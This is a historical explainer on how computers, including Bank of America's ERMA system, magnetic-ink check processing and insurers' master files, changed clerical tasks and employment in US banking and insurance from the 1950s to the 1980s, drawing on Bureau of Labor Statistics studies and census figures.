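# What happened to clerical workers when banks and insurers computerized, and what it suggests about AI and office work

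## How did banks and insurers process paperwork before computers?

Banks and life insurance companies were among the first private businesses to use electronic computers for office work. In the United States they started in the mid-1950s, and by the early 1980s computers held most of the accounts and policies in both industries. People at the time called the change electronic data processing, or EDP. It took over tasks that many clerks had spent their days on, and enough time has passed to see how their numbers, pay and duties changed. That makes it a useful comparison for AI, which has begun to do much more general office work.

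A clerical worker here is an office employee who records, checks, files, types, computes or handles routine transactions. American statistics include bank tellers, bookkeepers, typists, file clerks, cashiers and office machine operators. *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reported about 9.6 million clerical workers in February 1960, or one in seven American workers. In 1910 the share was one in twenty.

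### The path of a check

Suppose that in 1950 a plumber deposited a $40 check from a customer who used another bank across town. The teller compared the plumber's checks with his list of them on the deposit slip, counted any cash and gave him a receipt. The checks and slip then went to the proof department, where clerks made sure that the checks in each deposit added up to the total on the slip and that the day's deposits together matched the amount the bank was about to credit to its customers.

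Large banks proved and sorted checks with a proof machine. The operator keyed in the amount of each check, and the machine stamped the bank's endorsement on it, dropped it into one of up to 32 pockets and printed the amount on two paper tapes, one for that pocket and one for the grand total. A competent operator could process 5,600 checks a day, according to Skousen's *Adaptability of Electronic Procedures to Bank Data Processing* (1962). Smaller banks often had no such machine. When the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia surveyed its district around 1960, about half of the banks with deposits under $5 million still proved and sorted their checks without any major equipment.

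Clerks separated "on us" checks, written by the bank's own customers, from "foreign" checks, written by customers of other banks. Foreign checks often made up 60 to 70 percent of the pile, and the plumber's $40 check was one of them. Transit clerks listed it with others going the same way and sent the batch to a clearing house or a Federal Reserve Bank, which passed the check on to the customer's bank. A 1947 film about this stage, described on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2012), shows workers sorting checks by hand into a wooden rack, totalling them on an adding machine and packing them in envelopes.

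At the customer's bank the check went through proof again and then reached a bookkeeper, which in banking meant the person who kept depositors' accounts. She was usually a young woman not long out of high school. Checks then carried no account number, so her customers' ledger cards were in alphabetical order and every new customer meant an awkward reshuffling, according to *Banking automation*, a history by SRI, the Californian laboratory that later automated the work. She found the right card, put it in a bookkeeping machine, and entered the old balance and then the $40, and the machine printed the new balance. She also had to watch for overdrafts, checks that the customer had told the bank not to pay, and funds on hold, according to SRI's *ERMA and MICR, the Origin of Electronic Banking*.

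In many banks a second bookkeeper posted the same check again, to the customer's statement, so that a mismatch between the two records would expose a mistake. A clerk then filed the check under the customer's name, and once a month the bank mailed the statement with all the paid checks. According to Skousen, bank staff handled each check ten to twenty times, and it passed through an average of two and a third banks. In a 40-person branch, at least seven people did only this kind of clerical work, according to an article in *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing* quoted in Tedium (2021), a newsletter on the history of technology.

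### The path of a life insurance premium

Life insurance premiums involved less guesswork, since the company knew in advance who owed what and when. If a policyholder had $10,000 of coverage and owed a $200 premium every June, a billing clerk looked up the policy in May and prepared a notice with the name, policy number, amount and date. When the money came in, a cashier recorded it and another clerk marked the policy's ledger card as paid. If it did not, staff could see from the same card that the premium was unpaid, so they sent a reminder and, after a grace period, let the policy lapse.

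The payment then required two more calculations. The agent who had sold the policy earned a commission on it, a large share of the premium in the first year and a small one in later years, so the commission clerk needed to know the agent, the amount and the age of the policy. At 5 percent, for instance, he earned $10 on the June payment. Many policies also paid a dividend, which in life insurance is a refund of part of the premium when claims and expenses are lower than the company assumed. A clerk looked up the rate for the type of policy, the holder's age at purchase and the number of years in force, and multiplied it by the coverage. At $4 per $1,000, this policyholder received $40, which she could take in cash or use to cut her next bill to $160.

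Billing, commissions and dividends all drew on the same few facts about a policy, but separate departments often kept their own cards for it, so a change of address could mean updating several files. This duplication helps explain why insurers took to computers early. Paschell and Willis (1958), in *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Office Workers*, another Bureau of Labor Statistics publication, listed premium notices, dividends, agents' commissions and the millions of computations that actuaries needed among the jobs that large insurers could already give to a computer.

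### Machines before the computer

Much of this work was already partly mechanical by 1950, but in the nineteenth century a bank bookkeeper wrote every entry by hand in an enormous bound book called a Boston ledger. The bank kept the only full record, and customers occasionally brought in their passbooks to be balanced. A busy day could mean as many as 700 entries, according to the Norwood Historical Society's *Boston Ledger Now Mere Memory As Automation Invades Banking Scene*, a 1962 local newspaper article.

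Clerks spent much of the day preventing and correcting errors. William Burroughs, a bank clerk who invented a practical adding machine in the 1880s, estimated that he spent half his time guarding against mistakes and another quarter finding the ones he had made anyway. This story comes from his company's publicity, so the fractions may not be accurate. Adding machines took over the arithmetic. Around 1910, manufacturers began to sell machines that could post a ledger, printing the date, the entry and the new balance. A 1926 model kept separate totals of checks, deposits and balances, so a clerk could verify a whole run of posting against figures calculated beforehand.

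Punched cards mechanized more of the work. A keypunch operator typed the data from a paper document onto a card as holes, and tabulating machines then sorted the cards and totalled them. Herman Hollerith developed the system for the 1890 census. It suited life insurers well because they could reuse the same set of cards. A clerk sorted them by due date to print the bills, then by agent to total the commissions. Large insurers had worked this way for decades before they bought computers. Banks adopted punched cards later. A manufacturer offered them a punched-card accounting system at their 1938 convention, and in the Philadelphia survey 92 percent of banks with deposits over $100 million had one, against 8 percent of those with $20 million to $100 million and none of the smaller ones. Nearly all banks, large and small, had bookkeeping machines.

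The Philadelphia survey, which Skousen reproduces, gives an average of about 800 items a day for a conventional bookkeeping machine on regular checking accounts, not far above the 700 entries a hand bookkeeper made on a busy day. The two figures are hard to compare because one is an average and the other a peak. The survey also warns readers to use its numbers with discretion, partly because some operators ran their machines for only part of the day. Much of the machines' benefit probably came from accuracy and from printed statements, which a bank with a Boston ledger had not been able to offer.

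### Why banks looked for something faster

Two figures turn up in most accounts of what came next. Around 1950 Bank of America, then the largest bank in the world, was adding checking accounts at a rate of 23,000 a month, and an experienced bookkeeper could post 245 accounts in an hour, or about 2,000 in a working day. Branches were closing their doors by 2 p.m. to get through the day's posting. Both figures appear in the history by SRI, then the Stanford Research Institute, which the bank brought in that year to study the problem, so they come from close to the events. Spicer (2023), in *ERMA Can Do It!*, gives them too, in nearly the same words, and that makes him a repetition more than a second witness. (He also has the bank processing two billion checks a year by 1948, which cannot be squared with the 750 million he gives for 1966.)

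The hourly rate is for a good operator working at full speed. In the Philadelphia survey, one conventional machine handled only about 1,000 regular checking accounts. At that ratio, 23,000 new accounts a month required about 23 more machines each month, with people to run them. At SRI's rate, they would have required about 12, assuming bookkeepers posted every account once a day.

Either way, the bank needed more new bookkeepers to replace those who left than to handle growth. A. R. Zipf, a vice president of the bank, told a congressional subcommittee in 1957 that it employed more than 2,300 bookkeepers, over 90 percent of them young women. He said that turnover among them in 1956 had been 78.1 percent, mostly because of marriage and other family reasons. That works out to around 1,800 departures a year, or 150 a month. Fisher and McKenney (1993), in *The development of the ERMA banking system*,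 a scholarly history of the project, also describe banks that could neither keep up with the checks nor keep their bookkeepers.

Other banks had the same problem. Americans wrote about 3.5 billion checks a year before the Second World War, 8 billion in 1952 and 14 billion in 1961. At first, banks handled the growing volume by hiring. Their employment rose 65 percent between 1946 and early 1960, while nonfarm employment rose 20 percent. Economists at the Philadelphia Fed calculated that at that rate banks would employ the entire labor force by 2100. Banks' wage and salary costs nearly doubled between 1950 and 1957. Bank of America asked the established office machine makers for an electronic system, but they declined, so it paid SRI to build one, called ERMA. The commercial version read account numbers directly from checks, where they were printed in magnetic ink characters (MICR).

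### Tasks, jobs and positions

A job is a set of tasks, and employers can divide the same tasks among jobs in different ways. The Philadelphia survey found that in some banks, a bookkeeper ran her machine for part of the day and spent the rest sorting and filing checks. In others, she ran it all day while special clerks did the sorting and filing. An automatic check sorter would take over part of each bookkeeper's work in the first kind of bank but leave her job in place. In the second kind, it might take over nearly everything a sorting clerk does.

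A machine can also remove tasks while the number of jobs grows. The hours of labor a bank needs equal the number of checks multiplied by the time each one takes. At one minute each, 10,000 checks a day take about 167 hours. If a machine cuts the time to 30 seconds while the volume rises to 25,000, the bank needs about 208 hours, and therefore more clerks. Some of the extra volume may come because the machine has made checking accounts cheaper or better, which economists call demand response. Some would have come anyway, and telling the two apart is difficult. Paschell and Willis noted in 1958 that the number of office workers had kept rising despite typewriters, adding machines, billing machines and punched cards. Their figures show clerical workers rising from one in ten of all workers in 1940 to one in eight in 1950. So office machines don't necessarily shrink office work, though the figures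 don't show that the machines caused the growth.

Finally, a position can disappear without anyone losing a job. Weinberg studied 20 offices that had installed large computers. A year after installation, the units whose work the computers had taken on had shrunk by about 25 percent, from about 2,800 people, but only nine people had been laid off. The rest of the reduction came from transfers and attrition, meaning that people quit, retired or died and were not replaced. Over four years, total office employment rose by an average of 7 percent at the 17 offices with figures, while clerical employment nationally rose 15 percent. Much of this kind of displacement falls on people who are never hired, such as school leavers who would have filled the vacant positions.

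### Timeline, 1954 to 1981

- 1954: An American business firm completes its first computer installation. Metropolitan Life, the New York insurer, installs a UNIVAC, one of the earliest commercial computers, in the same year.
- 1955: SRI demonstrates its ERMA prototype in September. In October Bank of America starts using a large general-purpose computer.
- 1956: The American Bankers Association recommends magnetic ink characters as the common machine language for checks.
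- 1959: General Electric delivers the first production ERMA system to Bank of America.
- 1962: Skousen describes tellers' machines that connect by telephone line to a central computer, chiefly for savings accounts.
- 1966: Twelve ERMA centers serve all but 21 of Bank of America's 900 branches.
- 1967: Barclays opens a cash machine in Enfield, north London, which historians usually count as the world's first.
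- 1979: Mid-Continent Banker (1979), a trade magazine, carries articles on cash machines for small banks and on a network of customer terminals that links nine banks and 150 branches.
- 1981: An advertisement in Mid-Continent Banker offers banks a place in a shared Oklahoma network, with more than 120 sites where customers can deposit, withdraw and transfer money at any hour.

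## Which tasks did computers take over, and which did they create?

Bank of America's ERMA system took over posting checks to customers' accounts, along with most of the related checking, sorting and statement work. People still had to read the amount on each check and key it in. At insurers, computers similarly kept the records and did the arithmetic, while clerks prepared the information to be entered. Both industries lost many record-keeping tasks and gained a good deal of typing, some of which lasted only a few years.

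### How ERMA handled a check

Stanford Research Institute's *A Machine to Perform the Bookkeeping of Checking Accounts*, a brochure on the 1955 prototype, follows a $19 check from an imaginary customer, Harold Brown. His checks carried the number 15711756, which combined his branch number, 157, with his account number, 11756. The number appeared on the front in ordinary figures and on the back as rows of short magnetic bars for the machine to read.

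Checks reached ERMA in bundles, in random order, from about ten branches. An operator picked up Brown's check, read the amount, pressed the keys for 19.00 and put the check in a slot. A reader took the account number from the bars and set it on the keyboard automatically. The operator then pressed an entry bar, and the machine did the rest:

1. It looked up Brown's balance on a magnetic drum, a spinning metal cylinder that held the current balance of every account. It also looked for stop-payment orders and for holds on his funds.
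2. If Brown had stopped payment on a $19 check, or if the check would overdraw his account, a light flashed and the machine went no further with it. A supervisor sent overdrafts to the branch, where staff decided whether to pay them.
3. Otherwise it subtracted $19 and recorded the new balance on the drum in place of the old one.
4. It printed the account number and the amount on a paper tape beside the operator, and later copied them onto a magnetic tape that held the month's transactions for each account.
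5. At the end of the month it calculated the service charge and printed Brown's statement from the tape.

Bookkeepers had posted statements daily because nobody could have typed a month's worth at once. Printing them all at once was hard even for a machine. When the project began, the fastest printer available managed three lines a second and would have needed five days and nights to print statements for 50,000 accounts. By 1955 printers had reached ten lines a second, and the engineers expected fifteen, which would print a 25-line statement in under two seconds.

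A separate machine put the paid checks in order so that the bank could mail them with the statements. It read one digit of the account number at a time. Brown's check, with an account number ending in 56, dropped into pocket 6 on the first run and pocket 5 on the next. Between runs, staff gathered up the piles and fed them in again, for five runs in all. The sorter handled 36,000 checks an hour, but with five runs it could finish at most 7,200. It rejected just under 1 percent of the checks, and people had to deal with those.

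### Why the ink was magnetic

Reading the account number was the hardest part of the project. SRI first tried light-sensitive readers with colored and fluorescent inks, which worked in the laboratory but failed too often on checks that banks had stamped with endorsements and cancellations. A magnetic reader responds only to the iron oxide in the ink, so stamps and dirt don't affect it. It could also detect a second check stapled behind the first.

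The American Bankers Association's committee considered bars, fluorescent ink and several other systems before it settled on magnetic numerals, which both people and machines can read. These became the MICR line at the foot of the check. The choice made work for check printers, who now had to closely control the shape, position and inking of each character. Skousen cites an estimate that a print run could go wrong in 277 ways with magnetic ink, compared with 17 before.

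A bank could print the account number on a check in advance, but the customer filled in the amount by hand. So under MICR a proof machine operator read the amount and keyed it, and the machine printed it in magnetic ink beside the account number. Sorters and computers could then read the whole line.

In 1950, the plumber's $40 check needed keying at least four times, by the proof operators at both banks and by the two bookkeepers who posted it to the ledger and the statement. With MICR, one operator could key it once. The production version of ERMA read the amounts from the checks, so bookkeepers no longer had to key them.

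### How much faster was it?

The production model of ERMA handled 550 accounts a minute, or 33,000 an hour, according to Pantelidou's *ERMA*, a study of the system's buildings and its effect on the bank's branches. According to SRI, an experienced bookkeeper posted 245 an hour. At those rates, one ERMA did as much posting as about 135 bookkeepers.

The bank's saving was probably smaller than 135 bookkeepers per machine. According to Pantelidou, ERMA replaced 2,500 bookkeepers, and SRI counts 32 machines in the first order, or about 78 bookkeepers per machine. That figure is rough because the number of accounts was growing, so without ERMA the bank would have needed more than 2,500. But ERMA also needed operators, programmers and people to deal with rejected checks, whom the 135 leaves out. The 135 also assumes that the machine ran at full speed all day.

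The ERMA prototype's output depended heavily on the four operators who shared it. The machine took half a second to process an average item, so it could handle about 7,200 an hour. Proof operators in the 1980s keyed 1,300 to 2,000 checks an hour. At that rate, the four ERMA operators would have entered between 5,200 and 8,000 an hour in total, and the machine would have been idle part of the time unless they averaged at least 1,800 each.

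### How an insurer converted

Insurers converted in stages, even though many already had their policy data on punched cards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Impact of Office Automation in the Insurance Industry* describes a large life insurer that installed its first computer in the mid-1950s. For the first few years, it used the computer only for the actuarial work of studying death rates and calculating the reserves it had to hold against future claims. Policyholders didn't depend on this work from day to day, so managers felt they could experiment without upsetting customers.

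The company then moved on to the big clerical jobs: premium billing, premium accounting, dividends and agents' commissions. At first it converted the four existing files, each holding part of the record for millions of policyholders. Later it merged them into one master file. By 1965 it was also using that file for loans to policyholders, and it later set up computer centers outside the home office and linked them to the home office by wire.

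Most of the clerical saving probably came from merging separate files into one master file. Suppose a policyholder had a $200 premium due in June and a $40 dividend. When the files were separate, someone had to get the dividend from one department's records before another could bill her for $160, and a third department worked out the agent's $10 commission. With a master file, the computer could do all of this in one run, and a clerk changed her address only once if she moved. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected consolidation to save much more clerical labor than the computer itself had.

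One company had kept 14 separate files on each policy, spread among its agents, branches and home-office departments. This made some sense because most of the clerks were young women who stayed only a few years, and a clerk who kept a single file needed very little training.

Companies that started later converted faster. Those that bought a computer in 1955 had moved an average of three functions onto it within two years, and those that bought one between 1961 and early 1963 had moved more than seven. The later buyers were smaller, had better machines, and could draw on other companies' experience.

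The master file took much longer to arrive. Of 226 insurers that had installed or ordered computers by 1963, only 66 had a consolidated system, and few of those had made full use of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technology and Labor in Five Industries* (1979) found insurers still keeping as many as 12 records on a single policy, often with some out of date. So about 25 years after the first installations, insurers still had plenty of duplicated clerical work to remove.

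Companies sometimes computerized work for reasons other than saving labor. After computerizing two large clerical operations, one car insurer put its claims on the computer to work out which drivers to turn down.

### What insurers reported in 1963

The Bureau of Labor Statistics carried out the best survey of these changes. In the spring of 1963 it wrote to every insurer that had an office with at least 250 employees, and to a sample of smaller insurers. The 410 companies that replied employed 89 percent of the industry's workers. Late that year it sent a longer questionnaire to the 305 that had a computer, had ordered one or were renting time on someone else's. About four in five answered, including 206 that already had their own computers.

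Those 206 companies told the bureau whether the computer had reduced or increased employment in five kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Fell | Stayed the same | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating tabulating machines | 69.5% | 19.7% | 9.4% |
| Routine record-keeping | 66.5% | 23.2% | 6.9% |
| Operating calculating machines | 53.2% | 39.5% | 3.0% |
| Keypunching | 12.4% | 36.5% | 48.5% |
| Supervising these groups | 16.7% | 63.5% | 14.6% |

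The rows don't quite add up to 100 because some companies skipped a question.

Computers did the same work as tabulating machines, so many companies could close their several tabulating units. Routine record-keeping meant checking, copying, sorting and searching files. The bureau's list of static or shrinking jobs included clerks who kept premium ledger cards, those who recorded payments, and those who worked out a policy's cash value with a rate book and a hand calculator.

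The percentages count companies, not jobs, so an insurer that lost two tabulating jobs counts as much in the table as one that lost 200. Tabulating machine operators made up about 1 percent of office employment in these companies, and keypunch operators about 2 percent. General clerical workers made up 62 percent. Of the companies, 40 percent expected to have more general clerical workers by 1966, and 26 percent expected fewer. Total office employment in the industry was still growing at the time.

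The answers also came from managers, who had to judge how much of a change was due to the computer and how much to mergers, new types of policy or business growth. The survey is good evidence of which tasks computers removed, but weak evidence of how many jobs they eliminated.

### The new jobs

Computer units in the surveyed companies grew from about 600 people in 1954 to about 16,000 in 1963. That was still only 4 percent of their office staff. The bureau has a breakdown for 15,238 of them:

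| Work | People | Share of computer staff |
|---|---|---|
| Keypunching and verifying | 5,631 | 37% |
| Other clerical support | 3,429 | 23% |
| Planning and programming | 3,290 | 22% |
| Operating the computer and its equipment | 2,221 | 15% |
| Supervising | 598 | 4% |
| Maintenance | 69 | under 1% |

The planning and programming group included systems analysts, who worked out what the computer had to do for a task such as premium billing, and programmers, who turned this into detailed instructions. A typical company had eight people in the group, and one with a large computer had 22. Console operators ran the computer, and other operators looked after the printers and the machines that copied data from cards to tape. A typical company had only about six operators in total, and those with large computers did not have many more.

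Computers also brought some night work into the office. More than half of the companies ran them on two or three shifts, partly because the machines were expensive. An operator could print thousands of premium notices overnight for the day staff to mail in the morning. Programmers and clerks seldom worked these shifts.

The clerical support staff included tape librarians, who catalogued and stored the reels, and coding clerks, who turned information into codes for the keypunch operators. The support staff and keypunch operators together made up 60 percent of the staff in the new computer units. Women held nearly all of these clerical jobs but few of the programming jobs.

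### Why keypunching grew and then shrank

When an insurer converted to computers, it had to put years of old files on punched cards, and some companies hired extra keypunch operators or ran night shifts to do it. Once they finished, they needed fewer operators. Companies that had kept a keypunch group in each tabulating unit could also close those groups as the computer took over the units' work. Companies were at different stages of conversion, which is why the survey found keypunching up in nearly half of them and down in an eighth.

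Insurers still had to punch cards for new transactions every day, and they looked for ways to avoid that work too. The most successful was the turnaround form. The computer printed a premium bill in characters that an optical scanner could read, the policyholder returned its stub with the payment, and the scanner read the policy number and the amount. Two of the companies that had scanners in 1963 processed about 10,000 of these stubs a day. They no longer needed keypunch or verifier operators for the job, only two people to start the runs and deal with the stubs the scanner rejected.

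By mid-1963, only eight insurers had scanners, but another 32 had ordered them or had definite plans to. Those 40 companies employed more than 2,000 keypunch operators. Of these operators, 44 percent worked for companies that expected to cut keypunching by 1966, compared with 17 percent of operators at other insurers.

Insurers found other ways to avoid typing in data. Some gave agents cards to mark with a special pencil, and a machine punched holes where the marks were. Sixteen companies used the banks' magnetic ink. With a policyholder's permission, the insurer printed a monthly check drawn on her bank account in characters the bank's sorter could read, so it didn't have to send a bill.

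By 1979 turnaround billing had spread widely. Scanners in use read about 5,000 payments an hour, and faster equipment on the market could read more than 40,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. One insurer replaced keypunching with an electronic pen, which entered items from a printed form when a clerk touched them. It cut a staff of 11 to nine and processed nearly twice as many bids and proposals, so output per person more than doubled. This was an unusually good case, since the bureau reported that such devices usually cut data entry time by 30 percent.

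Scanning worked best when the company had printed the document itself and knew what it would contain. Someone still had to type in other information, though not necessarily on a keypunch. In 1979, most of the equipment in insurers' branches was for keying data into the home-office computer. Other staff had probably taken over some of the keypunch operators' typing.

### What bank staff still did by hand in the 1980s

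Banks had the same difficulty with checks. *Technology and Its Impact on Labor in Four Industries* (Belitsky, Lyon and colleagues, 1986), another Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin, describes a process much like that of the early 1960s. Tellers sent checks to the proof department in bundles, and operators there still keyed each amount by hand.

An operator typically handled 1,300 to 2,000 checks an hour. Skousen's competent operator of 1962 handled 5,600 a day, or 700 an hour over eight hours, so the work had probably become two or three times faster, though an hourly rate may leave out breaks and slack periods. The largest banks had sorters that could read up to 100,000 checks an hour. At full speed, one of these sorters read as many checks as 50 to 77 operators keyed. In practice a bank needed fewer operators for each sorter, because the same check could go through it several times.

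Belitsky and colleagues called proofing the most labor-intensive part of check handling and expected no great improvement in the equipment for several years. Proofing was an entry-level job with on-the-job training and high turnover. Sorter operators needed more training, moved around more and were less likely to quit.

Electronic payments could have eliminated the keying, but they were still rare. American banks processed about 40 billion checks in 1984. Automated clearing houses, which pass payments such as salaries and Social Security benefits between banks as computer records, handled 557 million transactions, or about one for every 70 checks. The work on large transfers between banks had changed more. Several clerks had once taken the order, verified the account and made the entries, but in the 1980s one clerk could take the order by telephone and type it into a terminal.

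Computers made tellers' work faster. Commercial banks were slower than savings banks to connect their tellers to a central computer, but Bank of America put terminals in more than 1,000 branches in 1974. With a terminal, a teller could find a customer's balance in a few seconds instead of several minutes. She could also post deposits and withdrawals directly.

One bank estimated that its terminals raised teller productivity by 20 percent, enough for ten tellers to do the work of 12. Electronic journaling, which stored each transaction as the teller entered it, added another 4 to 5 percent because she no longer had to run a long adding machine tape to check her day's work. Both figures are individual banks' estimates from a trade magazine and may be higher than most banks achieved.

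The savings could be much larger on a single task. At one bank, three tellers each spent five hours a day counting a big customer's deposit of 16 to 19 bags of coins and notes. After the bank bought a small computer and counting machines, one teller did the job in an hour, with half an hour's help from another. The equipment paid for itself in ten months. Few of a teller's tasks were so repetitive, though cash machines were beginning to take over the simplest ones.

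## Did the number of clerical jobs fall?

The number of clerical jobs in the United States rose almost continuously while banks and insurers computerized. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, applied a common set of occupations to the censuses from 1950 to 1980 and counted 6.9 million clerical workers in 1950 and 19.1 million in 1980. In the yearly figures, which start in 1958, the only real fall came in 1982, during a deep recession.

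Insurers with computers kept adding office staff, but more slowly than before. A few occupations, such as tabulating machine operator, almost disappeared.

### Insurers with computers

In Weinberg's 20 offices, the units that lost work to the computer shrank by about a quarter, but total office employment rose. The 1963 insurance survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics covered many more companies and a longer period. In it, 207 companies reported their office employment, excluding sales agents and custodial staff, for January of 1954, 1957, 1960 and 1963. Their combined office staff rose by 32 percent over those nine years, to nearly 366,000.

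To find out whether computers had slowed this growth, the bureau separated companies that had bought a computer at least five years earlier from those that had bought one more recently. It chose five years because companies finished their major conversions within that time. Some hired temporary clerks during the conversion, which would have hidden any saving in clerical labor.

| Companies | Number | Office staff, 1963 | Growth 1954–57 | Growth 1957–60 | Growth 1960–63 | Growth 1954–63 |
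|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a computer for five years or more | 54 | 215,473 | 13.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 31.3% |
| Had a computer for less than five years | 127 | 136,594 | 10.7% | 10.2% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
| Had a computer on order | 16 | 6,019 | 14.0% | 3.1% | 20.8% | 42.0% |
| Rented time from a service bureau | 10 | 7,825 | 9.6% | −13.7% | −5.5% | −10.6% |

Among the early adopters, growth in office staff slowed from 4.2 percent a year in the first three years to 2.4 percent a year in the last three. Among the later adopters, it stayed at about 3.4 percent a year throughout. The bureau concluded that computers begin to slow the growth of office staff once a company has finished converting to them.

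The effect was small even if the computers caused all of it. If the early adopters' office staff had grown as fast as the later adopters' from 1960 to 1963, it would have reached about 222,000, or 6,600 more than the actual number. If it had kept growing at its 1954–57 rate, it would have been about 11,600 larger. So the early adopters ended up with 3 to 5 percent fewer office jobs than they might have had, but still more than they started with.

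It's hard to be sure that computers caused even this much. The early adopters averaged about 4,000 office staff each, compared with 1,100 at the later ones, and big, established insurers may have been running out of room to grow. The bureau thought this couldn't explain the whole gap, but it had no good measure of how much business each company handled.

The timing of file conversions may also have made the computer's effect look larger than it was. Early adopters were converting their files around 1954–57, and many later adopters were still converting theirs in 1960–63. Temporary clerks may have inflated each group's growth while it was converting.

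The best evidence that computers had an effect is that the early adopters were growing faster than the later ones in 1954–57 but more slowly by 1960–63. A fixed difference between large and small companies wouldn't explain that reversal, but business at the large companies could have slowed for other reasons in the same years.

The two small groups at the bottom of the table show how much factors other than computers affected staffing. The 16 companies still waiting for their first computer grew the most, by 42 percent. The only group that shrank was the companies that had no computer of their own and rented time on others. With so few companies in each group, a merger or two could produce changes this large.

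Managers had little doubt that computers saved labor. Officials at several large insurers said they no longer had to hire more clerks for billing, accounting and collections when business grew. One estimated that employees on a particular operation could process two or three times as much work as they had with punched-card equipment. Other companies told the bureau they couldn't make a comparison because they had reorganized, introduced new types of policy or not kept adequate records.

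### Policies per employee

The bureau did have a rough measure of output for life insurers, the number of policies in force. It calculated policies per office employee at 17 companies that had installed computers between 1954 and 1956, and so had the longest experience with them. These companies had about 98,000 office employees.

| | 1956–59 | 1959–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies in force | +3.5% | +3.7% |
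| Office employees | +6.8% | +1.6% |
| Policies per office employee | −3.1% | +2.1% |

An insurer with average results that had 1 million policies and 1,000 office employees in 1956 would have had 1,035,000 policies and 1,068 employees by 1959, and about 1,073,000 policies and 1,085 employees by 1962. Its policies per employee would have fallen from 1,000 to 969, then risen to 989. So six to eight years after these companies installed their first computers, they still had about 1 percent fewer policies per office employee than in 1956.

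This may not mean that their clerks had become less productive, because the number of policies is a poor guide to the amount of office work. If a company sells 50,000 policies in a year and cancels another 50,000, its staff have processed 100,000, but the number in force hasn't changed. Group policies, which an insurer sells to an employer to cover its whole staff, need much less work per person covered than individual ones. The measure also leaves out loans to policyholders, annuities, pension plans and the health policies that many life insurers sold.

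From 1959 to 1962 the number of policies per employee rose at 11 of the 17 companies and fell at six. Officials at some of the large companies where it fell said reorganizations and changes in the types of policy they sold had made the count unrepresentative.

The figures are better evidence about hiring. The number of policies grew at almost the same rate in both periods, while growth in office staff fell from 6.8 percent to 1.6 percent. Some of the earlier growth may have come from extra clerks needed for the conversion, and some of the later slowdown from computers that had begun to save labor.

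### Insurance and banking as a whole

Insurance companies employed 884,700 people in 1964, about 32 percent more than in 1954. Office staff at the surveyed companies grew by the same percentage, but that figure covers nine years instead of ten and excludes sales agents and custodial staff. Most of the industry's increase came in the first five years, and over the whole decade insurance employment grew much faster than nonfarm employment. Between 70 and 75 percent of the industry's employees in 1964, or roughly 620,000 to 660,000 people, did office work.

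The number of insurance adjusters, examiners and investigators, whom the census counts as clerical workers, rose from 33,000 in 1950 to 159,000 in 1980, growing much faster than the industry. They used computerized records, but much of their job was talking to claimants and to the people who treated or paid them. Hunt and Hunt found no sign that this growth was slowing.

In banking, the clearest data are for tellers. Their number rose from 67,000 in 1950 to 139,000 in 1960, 265,000 in 1970 and 476,000 in 1980, a sevenfold increase in 30 years. According to an American Bankers Association survey that Belitsky and colleagues cite, 21 percent of banks had some computerized operations in 1965, mostly on computers outside the bank, and 97 percent had them in 1980.

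The Current Population Survey, a government household survey much smaller than the census, gives yearly figures for tellers. Their number almost doubled, from 290,000 in 1972 to 569,000 in 1981. Over roughly the same period, from 1973 to 1984, the number of cash machines at banks rose from about 2,000 to almost 60,000.

In 1982 the number of tellers fell by 8,000 to 561,000. That change is too small to mean much by itself, particularly in a recession, since the survey and the adjusted census differ by 66,000 tellers for 1980. But the number didn't rise between 1983 and 1984, when the economy was recovering, and Hunt and Hunt thought this levelling off could be permanent.

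Tellers are only part of a bank's clerical staff, and while their number grew, banks lost back-office jobs. Across finance as a whole, the share of employees who were clerical workers fell between 1972 and 1982, which Hunt and Hunt took as a sign of automation. But the industry grew so fast that the number of clerical workers still rose considerably.

### All clerical workers

The table gives national figures, in thousands, for all clerical workers and for some of the occupations that computers affected most. Hunt and Hunt adjusted the figures to the categories of the 1970 census. The figures cover all industries, though tellers and adjusters worked mainly in banking and insurance.

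| Occupation | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clerical workers | 6,876 | 9,575 | 13,856 | 19,119 |
| *Share of all workers* | *12.0%* | *14.8%* | *18.1%* | *19.6%* |
| Bookkeepers | 744 | 973 | 1,633 | 1,804 |
| Bank tellers | 67 | 139 | 265 | 476 |
| Computer operators | 1 | 2 | 125 | 392 |
| Keypunch operators | 75 | 169 | 290 | 382 |
| Insurance adjusters and examiners | 33 | 59 | 102 | 159 |
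| File clerks | 118 | 152 | 383 | 316 |
| Telephone operators | 363 | 374 | 434 | 315 |
| Stenographers | 429 | 283 | 136 | 92 |
| Bookkeeping and billing machine operators | 27 | 54 | 67 | 37 |
| Calculating machine operators | 19 | 39 | 37 | 18 |
| Tabulating machine operators | 10 | 27 | 9 | 3 |

Clerical employment grew by 39 percent in the 1950s, 45 percent in the 1960s and 38 percent in the 1970s. It grew fastest in the 1960s, when most large banks and insurers were installing computers. It also grew faster than total employment, though by the 1970s its share of all jobs was rising more slowly.

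Under the 1980 census categories, clerical employment grew by 32 percent in the 1970s, from 12.8 million to 16.9 million. Under the earlier categories, it grew by 38 percent. Most of the difference comes from cashiers, whom the 1980 census moved from clerical work to sales. They were one of the fastest-growing occupations, rising from 885,000 to 1.65 million.

That 32 percent increase added about 4.1 million clerical workers. The number of computer equipment operators rose by 147 percent, or about 243,000 people, which was only 6 percent of the total increase. The number of secretaries, stenographers and typists grew by just 19 percent, but this added about 753,000 people because there were so many of them to begin with. The number of telephone operators, telegraphers and similar workers fell by 24 percent, or about 99,000 people.

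### Which occupations shrank?

The clearest loss was among tabulating machine operators. Their number almost tripled in the 1950s, reached about 27,000 in 1960 and fell to 3,345 by 1980. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had expected this decline. In 1963 it asked insurers about these jobs, and those that answered employed 4,357 operators, 79 percent of them at companies that expected to employ fewer by 1966.

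Operators of bookkeeping, billing and calculating machines followed the same course about ten years later. Their numbers rose in the 1950s, held roughly steady or grew in the 1960s, and fell by about half in the 1970s. Each of these occupations depended on a particular machine, so it grew as offices bought the machine and shrank when they replaced it.

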